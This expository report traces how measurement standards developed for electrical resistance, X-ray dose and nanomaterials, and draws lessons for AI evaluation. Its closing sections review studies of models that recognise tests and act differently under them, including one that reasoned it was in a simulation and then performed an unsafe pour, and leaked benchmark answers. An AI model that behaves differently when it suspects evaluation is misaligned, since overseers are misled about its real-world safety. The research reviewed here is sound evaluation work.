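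Germany founded a national laboratory in 1887, Britain in 1899, and the United States in 1901, with the National Bureau of Standards. Chance played some part in the bureau's founding. *Measures for Progress* (Cochrane, 1966), a history of the bureau, includes one account in which Samuel Stratton, who became its first director, visited Washington to invite the treasury secretary to give a speech and ended up discussing weights and measures with him. Work at the new laboratories soon showed that the absolute units and the recipes differed by measurable amounts.

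A conference in London in October 1908 kept the specifications for the ohm and the ampere and derived the volt from those two units. According to Silsbee, the argument over which specification to drop "waxed violent". When Lord Rayleigh, who presided, put the mercury ohm to a vote, he wondered aloud whether it was "a fifth wheel to the coach", since absolute measurements were already so precise.

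In the spring of 1910, scientists from Britain, France and Germany brought their standards to Washington for comparison. The British and German ohms differed by only ten parts per million. Results from the silver method agreed less closely, because wrapping part of the apparatus in filter paper made the deposit about 150 parts per million heavier. The delegates postponed the full specification for the ampere, and no official body ever adopted one. They still agreed on common values, which took effect on 1 January 1911, fifty years after the British Association set up its committee.

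### Drift and the return to absolute units

To preserve the ohm, the National Bureau of Standards kept a group of its best resistors and assumed that their average stayed constant. Staff compared them at least once a year and replaced any whose resistance had drifted from the rest. This method catches a single faulty resistor but misses a drift that all of them share. Over the following decades, some countries' electrical units drifted nearly 0.01% from the average across countries. In 1935 the French laboratory lowered its ohm by 69.5 parts per million and raised its volt by 76.

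After the Second World War, two calculations suggested that the American ohm had grown since 1939, by 7.5 and 8 parts per million, but their close agreement was a coincidence. The first assumed that a set of reference resistors near Paris had kept drifting at its pre-war rate. The second took the midpoint between the American and British ohms, but the British laboratory then found that its own reference resistors were unreliable. After it switched to better ones, everyone accepted an American increase of only 0.9 parts per million. Even that figure depends on the assumption that the Paris resistors hadn't changed, and Silsbee uses the episode to argue that units need an absolute basis.

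By then the laboratories had decided to abandon the recipes, which had become less useful as more people could send a resistor to a national laboratory for testing. Physicists had also discovered that silver has two isotopes, whose masses differ by about 2%, so the weight of a deposit depends on the mixture. In 1933 delegates to an international conference confirmed the change to absolute units and hoped to make it in 1935. Accurate absolute measurements took longer than expected, so the date moved to 1940, and the war then delayed the change until 1 January 1948, 85 years after the British Association's committee had recommended absolute units. One old ohm became 1.00049 absolute ohms.

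Today's best standard relies on physics that nobody knew in 1948. In a very cold, thin layer of semiconductor in a strong magnetic field, resistance settles at fixed steps:

R = h / (ie²)

In the quantum Hall effect, which Klaus von Klitzing discovered in 1980, electrical resistance changes in steps with values of h/(ie²), where h is Planck's constant, e is the charge of an electron and i is a whole number. The first step is about 25,813 ohms, whatever the size of the sample. Laboratories adopted a common value for this resistance in 1990. Since 2019 the international system of units has fixed h and e exactly, so each step is exact too. A laboratory can now reproduce the ohm without relying on resistors that may have drifted.

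### X-rays before the roentgen

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and by 1896 people knew that the rays could cause injury. Doctors judged doses by how much the skin reddened, or by changes in photographic strips, selenium cells and tablets that changed colour. But skin reacts differently from patient to patient, and reddens only after the patient has received the dose. The other methods had only rough, empirical relationships to one another. As late as 1932, *A Discussion of the Methods Used for Measuring Roentgen-Ray Applied Intensity* warned radiologists that they could not depend on chemical and biological methods.

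In 1908 the French physicist Paul Villard had already proposed a better method, measuring X-rays by the electric charge they release in air. Laboratories hardly used it before 1920, according to Lauriston Taylor's *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (National Bureau of Standards, 1981). Taylor had joined the bureau in 1927 to run its X-ray work.

In the meantime X-rays had become much more dangerous. In 1912 and 1913 William Coolidge of General Electric developed a far more powerful and reliable tube. At a New York dinner to introduce it, Coolidge ran it at full power in front of the guests, who had little protection. Military doctors used the new tube widely in the First World War, and hundreds of doctors and technicians suffered severe injuries or died from their exposure. By the end of the war, the profession feared it might have to give up X-rays unless it found better protection.

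Radiologists held their first international congress in London in July 1925 and spent almost all of the opening scientific session on units and standards. The second congress, in Stockholm in 1928, adopted the roentgen, which was very close to the unit Villard had proposed 20 years earlier. One roentgen is the amount of X-rays that produces enough ions to carry one electrostatic unit of charge in a cubic centimetre of air at 0 °C and normal pressure.

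### How a free-air chamber works

A free-air ionization chamber turns this definition into a measurement:

1. A metal plate with a hole of known area lets a narrow beam of X-rays into a box of air.
2. The beam passes between two electrically charged plates without touching either. The X-rays knock electrons out of the air molecules, and these electrons knock out many more.
3. The voltage pulls the charges to the plates before they can recombine.
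4. An instrument measures the charge that reaches a central strip of one plate. Guard strips on both sides keep the electric field straight, so the central strip collects charge from a known length of the beam.

With a correction for the temperature and pressure of the air, the exposure in roentgens is

X = Q / (AL)

where Q is the charge in electrostatic units, A is the area of the hole and L is the length of the collecting strip, both in centimetre units. With a hole 8 millimetres across and a strip 5 centimetres long, the volume is 2.5 cubic centimetres. A beam of ten roentgens per minute would then produce a current of only about 0.14 billionths of an ampere. A 1% error in the diameter of the hole would change the result by 2%.

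*Design of Free-Air Ionization Chambers*, by Wyckoff and Attix, covers what a designer has to control, including plate spacing, distortion of the electric field and absorption of X-rays by the air. If the plates are too close together, electrons hit them before releasing all their charge in the air, and the reading is too low. The first German standard used compressed air to save space, but many of the ions recombined before they reached the plates, and it read up to 15% too low. An early chamber at Harvard also read 10% to 15% too low because of its design. The two laboratories might have found fairly good agreement if they had compared only their results.

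### The comparison of 1931

The standard chamber that Taylor first built in Washington was impractical to take abroad. Taylor then found that fine wires around the edges could keep the electric field uniform in a smaller box, so most of the dimensions could be cut to a third or a quarter. In 1931 Taylor took the smaller chamber to Europe with about 310 pounds of equipment.

At Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the first measurements from the two instruments agreed closely. The next day the scientists compared the instruments part by part and found several differences. The largest was an error in the area of the British instrument's hole, which had simply been drilled in lead. After the scientists corrected the errors, the instruments agreed to about 1%. Some of the errors had probably cancelled each other out on the first day.

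In Berlin, the American and German standards differed by just over 0.5%, although each was probably accurate only to about 1%. France had no national laboratory for this work, and a Paris hospital kept a standard based on radium. Its readings were in different units from Taylor's, so the comparison could establish only a ratio of about 2.2 between them. The hospital's physicist then adopted the free-air method, and the American bureau sent a copy of its chamber.

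About 25 years later, scientists at the bureau found that Taylor's portable chamber read low above about 160 kilovolts, by some 2% at 200. The Berlin tests had gone up to 180 kilovolts, so their results were slightly less reliable than they had seemed.

Modern standards agree more closely, but they still need checking. O'Brien, Lamperti and Boutillon (2003) found that American and international standards for medium-energy X-rays agreed within a combined standard uncertainty of 0.35%. Burns, Kessler and colleagues (2017) reported in *Key comparison BIPM.RI(I)-K2 of the air-kerma standards* that the British standard for low-energy X-rays had gradually drifted to about 1% below the international one.

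### Checking hospitals by post

An accurate national standard helps a patient only if the hospital's equipment is accurate too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began trials of a postal check in 1965 and regular audits with the World Health Organization in 1969. The agency mailed small dosimeters to hospitals, which gave them a stated dose of radiation and sent them back. The material in these dosimeters stored some of the energy and released it as light when heated, so the agency could work out the dose the hospital had delivered. By 2019 more than 2,300 centres in 135 countries had used the service, according to the IAEA's *SSDL Newsletter, No. 70* (2019).

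In the early results, a good average concealed large errors at individual centres. *The IAEA/WHO TL Dosimetry Service for Radiotherapy Centres 1969–1987* covers about 2,000 checks at some 700 centres. The average error was only about 0.25%, but the standard deviation of a single result was 6.7%. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 46% of results were off by more than 5%. The IAEA also tested its own dosimeters against primary standards and found a standard deviation of about 1%, so nearly all the variation came from the centres.

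Izewska, Bokulic and colleagues (2020) report in *50 Years of the IAEA/WHO postal dose audit programme for radiotherapy* that the share of acceptable results rose from about 50% in the early years to 99%. A result is acceptable if the stated and measured doses differ by no more than 5%. The audits were probably one cause of the improvement, because unacceptable results led to follow-up. In *The IAEA/WHO TLD postal programme for radiotherapy hospitals* (2000), 65% of hospitals passed on their first audit, compared with more than 80% of those that had been audited before, though hospitals that return may also be better run. Newer machines and better instructions for measuring doses also contributed to the improvement.

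Even the meaning of "within 5%" still varies. *Remote beam output audits* notes that some audit groups round the ratio of measured to stated dose to two decimal places before applying the limit, while others don't. A hospital with a ratio of 1.052 would pass if the group rounds and fail if it doesn't.

### What each stage waited for

The table counts from the cable failures of 1853–54 and from the first known X-ray injuries in 1896.

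| Stage | Electrical resistance | X-ray dose |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 1854 | 1896 |
| International definition | 1881 (27 years) | 1928 (32 years) |
| First laboratory standards | 1865 (11 years), about 1.3% too small | By 1925 (29 years), some reading 10–15% too low |
| National standards compared | 1910 (56 years), agreement to 0.001% | 1931 (35 years), agreement to 0.5–1% |
| Routine calibration | From 1901 in the US (47 years) | 1930s in a few countries (about 40 years) |
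| US federal law | 1894 (40 years) | 1968 for X-ray machines (72 years) |

The last row compares two kinds of law. The 1894 act defined units, while the 1968 act let the government set safety standards for products that emit radiation. Some states had regulated X-rays earlier.

Some of the delays came from physics. More frequent meetings would not have helped the committee of 1861 make an accurate ohm, because absolute measurements had errors that took decades to find. The German X-ray standard read low until its designer noticed that ions were recombining. Resistance standards could not use the quantum Hall effect until it was discovered.

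Institutions caused other delays. Villard proposed an X-ray unit in 1908, but radiologists had no international congress at which to adopt it until 1925. The measurements delayed the final move to absolute electrical units by five years, and the war and its aftermath delayed it by eight. The US bureau opened in 1901 but began serious X-ray research only in 1927, after radiologists pressed it to.

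Commercial need sometimes advanced measurement faster than injuries did. Radium cost about $70,000 a gram, so doctors wanted to know how much they were getting. The bureau began checking radium samples in December 1913, using a standard made after Marie Curie prepared an international one. Its instrument was little more than a gold-leaf electroscope in a lead box. Radium was also easier to measure, because the staff only had to compare one sealed sample with another. Still, the difference in timing fits the history of the ohm, since cable companies lost money whenever they couldn't find a fault.

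### Useful work with unfinished standards

An inaccurate unit can still be useful if everyone shares it. Suppose a cable has a resistance of ten units per mile and an engineer measures 3,000 units up to a fault, which puts the fault 300 miles away. If both measurements relied on the same coil and it was 1.3% too small, they would be wrong by the same proportion and the distance would still be right. If two firms made the measurements with coils that differed by 1.3%, the repair ship would arrive about four miles from the fault. The 1865 coils could therefore solve much of the telegraph companies' problem while physicists were still arguing about their true value.

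People could also make X-rays safer without a unit of dose. In the years around the First World War, hospitals bought lead glass under specifications that required only "adequate" or "sufficient" protection. The bureau put samples next to sheets of lead of known thickness and compared how much the X-rays passing through each darkened a photographic plate. Some of the "lead glass" turned out to be ordinary window glass. The method was imperfect because glass and lead scatter X-rays differently, but it was good enough to identify useless screens.

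German radiologists published protection rules in 1913 and their British colleagues did so in 1915, more than a decade before the roentgen. The American Roentgen Ray Society adopted similar rules in 1922. The early rules gave only partial protection. They did not prevent the wartime injuries, and doctors under military pressure often neglected precautions. Noah Dorsey, the physicist who tested the lead glass at the bureau, had to stop working with radium in 1919 because of severe burns to his fingers and hands.

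### Why AI may follow a different timetable

These intervals are a poor basis for forecasts about AI because they come from only two cases, both successes, and any forecast depends heavily on the starting date. If the need for AI measurement began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the same 27 to 32 years would put an international definition between 2049 and 2054. If it began with NIST's speech recognition tests in 1987, the definition should have arrived between 2014 and 2019.

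Some of the work could go much faster for AI. Taylor needed about three weeks in each country and carried the equipment by ship and train, whereas laboratories can download the same open model in hours and run it thousands of times. They also have statistical methods that the committee of 1861 lacked. The first joint exercise between AI institutes took about two months, including the search for the fault in Singapore's setup.

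Defining what to measure could take much longer for AI than it did for electricity. Telegraph engineers disagreed about the unit of resistance, but they could all rely on Ohm's law, which relates resistance to current and voltage. AI evaluators have no comparable law for capability or deception. Unlike copper wire, AI models can also train on test questions or behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers release new models every few months, whereas telegraph companies did not change conductors that often. Nanomaterials may be a closer comparison in this respect, because manufacturers keep producing new ones.

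The roentgen also shows that a precisely defined unit may not measure what matters most. It measures the effect of X-rays on air, but damage to a patient depends more directly on the energy that tissue absorbs. Radiologists used the roentgen for 25 years before an international commission adopted a unit of absorbed dose, the rad, in 1953. The gray replaced the rad in 1975. Measurements in air were useful because physicists could calculate the dose to tissue from them. AI evaluators would need an equally dependable way to infer from a model's benchmark score how much the model helps a novice.

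For AI, law may come before most of the other stages, since the European Commission can already demand access to models and fine their developers. The American law of 1894 also came early, and it treated two slightly different sets of units as equal. This did little harm because the two ohms differed by only about 0.05%, which engineers could ignore. AI laboratories, however, have obtained scores several percentage points apart for the same model, enough to put it on either side of a legal threshold.

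## How long nanomaterial measurement has taken

Nanomaterials contain particles or structures about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Serious work on testing their safety began only around 2000, so its history shows how fast a field can develop measurements with modern laboratories and statistics.

Nanomaterials also resemble AI more closely than electricity or X-rays do. The category is very broad, from cosmetic ingredients and carbon tubes in car batteries to particles that carry cancer drugs, and products came before the tests for them. In 2007 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, drew up its first list of nanomaterials to test. It chose from those already on sale or close to it, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *OECD Announces Launch of Nanomaterials Testing Program*.

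A nanomaterial's properties also depend on its preparation and surroundings, much as a model's score depends on its prompt and tools. In *Toward Achieving Harmonization in a Nanocytotoxicity Assay Measurement*, Elliott, Rösslein and colleagues (2017) found that plastic particles about 56 nanometres across formed clumps of about 1,258 nanometres in a liquid containing blood serum. Two laboratories can therefore start with the same bottle of particles and end up testing different things.

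### From the first laboratory to the latest guidelines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The US National Cancer Institute founds the Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory |
| November 2005 | The nanotechnology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first meets |
| September 2006 | The OECD sets up a working party on nanomaterials |
| November 2007 | The OECD launches its testing programme |
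| December 2007 | NIST completes its first nanoparticle reference materials |
| 2008 | The ISO committee publishes its first definitions |
| October 2011 | The European Commission recommends a definition of "nanomaterial" |
| June 2015 | The OECD publishes the results of its testing programme |
| June 2022 | The Commission revises its definition |
| July 2026 | The OECD publishes guidelines on dustiness and dissolution |

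The National Cancer Institute founded the Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory (NCL) with the FDA and NIST. According to the institute's *About the Nanotechnology Characterization Lab (NCL)*, the laboratory's first task was to develop tests that would make nanomedicines easier for regulators to review. An early plan, kept by the Nanotechnology Project, allowed about a year to test each material, including in animals. The laboratory's *Annual Report 2025* gives average project lengths of 0.8 to 2.5 years, depending on the scope and the number of batches. The laboratory has tested more than 600 materials and offers 91 free protocols and guides. Nearly a fifth of projects stop at the first screening because the samples are contaminated or their basic properties vary from batch to batch.

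The OECD's programme examined whether tests for ordinary chemicals also work for nanomaterials. It took seven years and covered 11 materials and more than 110 tests, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Seventeen countries and almost 100 organisations took part (OECD, 2015).

Under the European Commission's definition, a material counts as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. The Commission had planned to review the definition by December 2014 but finished more than seven years late. It kept the threshold and limited the definition to solid particles.

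Counting particles can give a very different answer from weighing them. Suppose a powder is made of round particles, 60% of them 50 nanometres across and the rest 500 nanometres across. The powder is a nanomaterial when classified by particle number, although the small particles make up only 0.15% of its mass.

### Why one particle has several sizes

NIST's first nanoparticle reference materials are gold spheres in water, with nominal diameters of 10, 30 and 60 nanometres. NIST measured them with several techniques and reported a separate value for each technique. The table combines NIST's *Gold Nanoparticles (Nominal 10 nm Diameter)*, *Gold Nanoparticles, Nominal 30 nm Diameter* and *Gold Nanoparticles, Nominal 60 nm Diameter*. Its uncertainties are at 95% confidence.

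| Technique | "10 nm" | "30 nm" | "60 nm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic force microscope: height of a dried particle | 8.5 ± 0.3 | 24.9 ± 1.1 | 55.4 ± 0.3 |
| Scanning electron microscope: area in an image | 9.9 ± 0.1 | 26.9 ± 0.1 | 54.9 ± 0.4 |
| Transmission electron microscope: area of the projected image | 8.9 ± 0.1 | 27.6 ± 2.1 | 56.0 ± 0.5 |
| Differential mobility: drag on a charged particle in gas | 11.3 ± 0.1 | 28.4 ± 1.1 | 56.3 ± 1.5 |
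| Dynamic light scattering (backscatter): random motion in liquid | none | 28.6 ± 0.9 | 56.6 ± 1.4 |
| Small-angle X-ray scattering | none | 24.9 ± 1.2 | 53.2 ± 5.3 |

The highest and lowest values differ by about three or four nanometres for all three materials. That difference is 33% of the lowest value for the smallest particles but only 6% for the largest.

For the smallest particles, the atomic force and mobility results have an E_n of nearly 9, far above the limit of 1 for agreement. Neither instrument has to be faulty, because NIST defines the measurand separately for each technique. The results are all traceable to the metre but aren't interchangeable, so a laboratory should compare its microscope's results with the value for that kind of microscope.

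NIST calls these numbers reference values rather than certified values because it has not fully investigated every suspected source of bias. In its 2021 report on the smallest particles, NIST also warns that the material contains clumps. It therefore limits the material's use to techniques that measure individual particles, and gives no values for light or X-ray scattering.

The choice of technique can also decide whether a particle falls below the EU's legal limit of 100 nanometres. An oval particle 80 nanometres wide and 150 long is below the limit if the laboratory measures its width, but above it if the laboratory uses the diameter of a circle with the same area, which is about 110 nanometres. Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues, in *25 years of research and regulation*, add that some definitions ignore clumps, some count each clump as one particle, and others count every particle inside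 it.

### A toxicity test in five laboratories

Earlier studies of similar nanomaterials had reached conflicting conclusions about toxicity. Elliott and colleagues compared results from NIST and four other institutes in Switzerland, South Korea, Thailand and the EU to find out which steps of a common test caused the variation.

The test uses a dye that living cells convert into a coloured substance, so less colour forms when fewer cells survive. A laboratory puts about 15,000 human lung cancer cells into each well of a 96-well plastic plate, waits a day, and adds nanoparticles at six concentrations. After another day or two, it removes the liquid, adds the dye, and measures the colour an hour later. The result is the EC50, the concentration that changes the reading by half. A lower EC50 means a more toxic substance.

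The coordinators sent every laboratory the same plastic nanoparticles, the same solution of cadmium sulphate (a known poison) and two stocks of cells. The laboratories bought their own serum, dye and plates, as they would in ordinary work. They tested each cell stock with and without serum and repeated the whole experiment three to eight times.

Each plate also had eight controls for finding the causes of any differences:

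| Contents of the wells | What they check |
|---|---|
| Cells with cadmium | Whether the test detects a known poison |
| Cadmium without cells; nanoparticles without cells | Whether either substance changes the colour reading by itself |
| Dye without cells | Background colour and the volume of liquid |
| Medium without cells from the start | Evaporation and other effects near the plate's edge |
| Untreated cells from one pipetting step | Cell growth and even filling |
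| Cells from separate pipetting steps (two controls) | Differences between steps, and effects of the solvents |

Without serum, the consensus EC50 for the nanoparticles was about 22 milligrams per litre for both stocks of cells. With serum it rose to between 53 and 57, which made the particles look less than half as toxic. But when the researchers used a computer model to estimate how many particles reached the cells, and based the EC50 on that estimate, it was about the same with and without serum. Clumping in serum had probably reduced the dose. The concentration in the liquid, though easy to control, was therefore a poor measure of exposure.

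The next table compares the average width of a single laboratory's 95% interval with the width of the consensus interval. A figure near 100% means that differences between laboratories added little to the width of the consensus interval.

| | Cell stock A | Cell stock B |
|---|---|---|
| Nanoparticles, no serum | 18% | 35% |
| Nanoparticles, serum | 59% | 33% |
| Cadmium, no serum | 67% | 98% |
| Cadmium, serum | 100% | 100% |

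In the worst case, a laboratory that relied on its own repeated experiments would have reported less than a fifth of the uncertainty. The perfect figures for cadmium with serum are less impressive than they look, because the EC50 fell between the two highest doses, which made each laboratory's own estimate very imprecise. For stock B, the consensus was 77 micromoles per litre, with an interval from 54 to 99.

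The controls and follow-up discussions revealed several causes of variation:

- **Rinsing.** One laboratory's nanoparticle EC50 for stock A was unusually low without serum, and its untreated wells also had too few cells. Its staff had removed the rinsing liquid with a vacuum, which pulled cells off the plate. When they used a pipette instead, their results for cadmium matched the consensus. The protocol required rinsing but did not say how hard.
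- **Leftover particles.** In three laboratories, nanoparticles in serum changed the colour reading even without cells, probably because staff had not removed all the liquid. The extra colour could make dead cells look alive.
- **Cell identity.** Both stocks had the same name, A549, and grew at the same rate, but they differed at one genetic marker. Without serum, the cadmium EC50 was about twice as high for stock B. The nanoparticle results did not differ, so a laboratory that tested only nanoparticles would have missed the problem.
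- **Dispersion.** The protocol did not fix how to mix the particles into the liquid or how soon to use them, which may have changed the clumping.

Elliott and colleagues left the unusual results out of the consensus. Excluding them was reasonable once they knew the cause, but it means the published intervals understate how much laboratories may differ on a first attempt. The researchers also set limits for most of the controls so that a new laboratory can check its technique before trusting a result.

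In a separate study, *Improving Quality in Nanoparticle-Induced Cytotoxicity Testing by a Tiered Inter-Laboratory Comparison Study*, Nelissen, Haase and colleagues (2020) ran the same kind of test in more laboratories, giving 15 in Europe the same cells, serum and particles. After a first round, they trained the staff and clarified the protocol, and agreement between the laboratories improved considerably.

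### What is settled and what is missing

Scientists and regulators broadly agree that the nanoscale runs from 1 to 100 nanometres. ANSI's *Building the Nano Standards Frontier* (2025) counts 114 published standards from ISO's nanotechnology committee and 40 more in development. The OECD has guidelines for measuring particle size, surface area, stability in water and toxicity by inhalation, among other properties.

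Some basic methods arrived only recently, including the OECD's test guideline on dissolution. A particle that dissolves quickly may behave like an ordinary chemical, so regulators need to know how fast it dissolves. The guideline was still a draft in January 2026, when a second round of comments closed (OECD, *Second commenting round on the draft Test Guideline*, 2025). The OECD published the final version on 2 July, together with a guideline on measuring how much dust a powder releases (Bergeson and Hutton, *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials*, 2026).

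Rasmussen and colleagues report that most alternatives to animal testing still lack validation for nanomaterials, as do methods that predict one material's toxicity from data on similar ones. Laboratories also struggle to measure nanoparticles in complex mixtures and need more reference materials. Projects to measure surface coatings and the concentration of particles in biological samples were still under way in 2025.

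### How regulators decided cases in the meantime

Regulators mostly adapted existing chemicals law to nanomaterials. The OECD recommended this approach in September 2013. An earlier OECD review, however, had found some standard tests inadequate because laboratories could not reliably deliver or track a dose of nanoparticles. In the United States, the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose not to define "nanomaterial". According to Rasmussen and colleagues, the EPA reviews substances with nanoscale structures, while the FDA also considers whether a product behaves differently from a conventional one.

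For medicines, a company can submit evidence about its own product without waiting for a general method. Privo Technologies, for example, developed an injectable form of the cancer drug cisplatin. The Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory began testing it in early 2024, including for effects on immune cells and rats, and a clinical trial began in 2025. By then, 24 of the laboratory's collaborators had brought products into human trials.

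Regulators can also restrict a product because the evidence is too weak to rule out harm. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white colouring, safe in food, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. At most half of the particles were smaller than 100 nanometres, which put the colouring at the edge of the EU definition of a nanomaterial, but the authority still assessed the small particles. The EU banned the colouring in food in 2022. British regulators reviewed the authority's opinion and did not follow it.

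### Which steps money and coordination shortened

The table uses the same stages as for electrical resistance and X-rays, counting from 2000. That starting date is again a judgement, because people were concerned about nanomaterials before there was any clear pattern of injuries.

| Stage | Nanomaterials | Electrical resistance | X-ray dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| International definition | 2008 (8 years) | 27 years | 32 years |
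| First standards | 2007 (7 years) | 11 years | 29 years |
| Comparison between laboratories | By 2013 for cell toxicity (13 years) | 56 years | 35 years |
| Routine checks or methods | 2008 for size (8 years); 2026 for dissolution (26 years) | 47 years | About 40 years |
| Law | 2009, for cosmetics in the EU (9 years) | 40 years | 72 years |

Money clearly helped with the gold materials. The National Cancer Institute asked for them and subsidised their development, and NIST finished them about three years after the laboratory opened. Coordination helped ISO publish its first definitions within three years of its committee's first meeting. Both projects could also use an existing unit, the metre, an advantage the early electrical and X-ray committees lacked.

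Test guidelines took much longer. The one for dissolution came almost 20 years after the OECD set up its working party. In 2017 Germany started the Malta Initiative to speed up this work, and the European Commission funded the science. But RIVM (2024), the Dutch public health institute, warned that nobody knew who would pay for future methods. *Priority List for making OECD Test Guidelines and Guidance Documents applicable* (Heunisch, Bleeker and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, set out priorities for the remaining work. The incentive to finish is strong because OECD members must accept one another's safety data when laboratories follow the agreed guidelines (Malta Initiative, 2025).

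One round of the toxicity test took only two or three days, so slow experiments do not explain most of the delay. Finding the rinsing fault required several laboratories, suitable controls and a conversation about a step that nobody had thought to specify. AI evaluators can run a test overnight, but they would still need to trace faults like this one. Singapore's low score in the first joint exercise had a similarly mundane cause.

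With enough funding, AI institutes could probably produce certified frozen models as quickly as NIST produced its gold particles. Defining terms such as deception may take longer than defining nanomaterials did, because they have no unit like the nanometre.

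## Keeping evaluation methods valid as models change

A certified frozen model would stay the same for years, but evaluators need to test leading models, which developers replace every few months. Researchers therefore have to validate an evaluation method quickly, or design it to work on models built after they validate it.

### Validation times and release dates

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

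The FDA takes much longer to qualify a biomarker. The median times for reviewing the letter of intent, waiting for a plan and reviewing that plan add up to 52 months, or 57 months using review times since 2020. This total is rough because the medians come from different sets of projects, and it covers only the steps before the applicant submits its full evidence.

The table shows how often two developers released a new leading model in 2026. It leaves out smaller and more specialised versions.

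| Developer | Releases | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 84, 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 (17 November) | 77, 56, 75 |

The average interval between releases is 72 days. At that rate, one developer would release about 22 models in 52 months. Even a minor version update can change test results. For example, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 is better than the June model at coding and multi-step knowledge work.

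An evaluator who covers the whole industry has even less time. Segreto's personal newsletter, *The Release Clock*, counts 23 flagship releases from seven developers in the first half of 2026, about one every eight days. NIST evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June and followed with a successor 59 days later.

An AI regulator would not have to copy the FDA's delays, some of which come from a shortage of money and staff. But even a process five times as fast would take 10 to 11 months. Tier 4 separates strong models from weak ones best when the top score is between 10% and 90%. If that score rose steadily, it was in that range for only about 12 months.

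### Saturation, leaked questions and new harnesses

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score too high for it to separate them. It is then no longer useful for ranking, but saturation matters less when the test only has to show whether a model is above a threshold. A model that scores 98% on the invented cyber benchmark has clearly passed the 20% threshold, so its developer has to run the study with novices. But the score cannot show how much further the model could go on harder networks.

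Leaked questions and faulty grading can make a benchmark misleading before it is saturated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this set of 500 software bugs, 18 months after launching it. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the task didn't describe.

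Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one included details from the release notes of the software it was fixing. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

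To find out how far the leak had spread, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI's own model did so too, which makes it less likely that the company was just trying to discredit a test on which rivals did well.

A harness can go out of date even if the questions stay secret. For example, a harness designed for one model working alone cannot measure what a team of AI agents could do on the same tasks. Evaluators can add the missing tools, but this creates a new test, which they have to link to the old one by equating.

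### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can make this distinction, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

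They rated each model by the area under the curve, the measure the FDA's reviewers used for kidney markers. Here it is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen test transcript higher than a randomly chosen real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found values up to 0.83, but it used different transcripts.

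This measurement has validity problems. GPT-5.4 almost never identified some coding and office tasks as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but it usually did when asked where the same transcripts came from. All the models tended to rate conversations as more realistic if Claude had written the responses. The model that wrote the response accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations, although it should have made no difference. The method also depends on models answering honestly, and it can't show whether they think about being tested when nobody asks.

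Other studies look at whether models express suspicion of a test without being asked. *SayDo* (2026) tests language models that control simulated robots. In runs with hazardous tasks and visible reasoning, models suspected a test 19% of the time when the task needed a single response and 6% of the time when the model acted step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

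The gap could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose these rates hold, suspicion causes the whole difference, and the model never suspects a test in real use. Its true rate of unsafe behaviour is then 39%. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, the measured rate is

0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36%

If a later version classifies 80% of runs as likely tests, the measured rate falls to 27%. The developer could report a nine-point improvement even though customers would see no change.

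But suspicion may not cause the whole difference. A model may be more likely to suspect a test when a task is obviously dangerous, and it might have refused such a task anyway. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation where the right response might be to refuse. It then guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

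Experiments on models' internals provide better evidence of cause and effect. According to Li and colleagues, several research groups changed models' behaviour on safety tests by strengthening or suppressing internal signals of being tested. The effect in ordinary evaluations may be smaller. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

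Sometimes a developer gives up on a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent how it would act in a real situation.

Evaluators can check how realistic a test looks by comparing it with real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar except on attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so similar rates are weak evidence that a score applies to real use. A much higher rate during the evaluation is a good reason to distrust the score.

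### Renewing the questions

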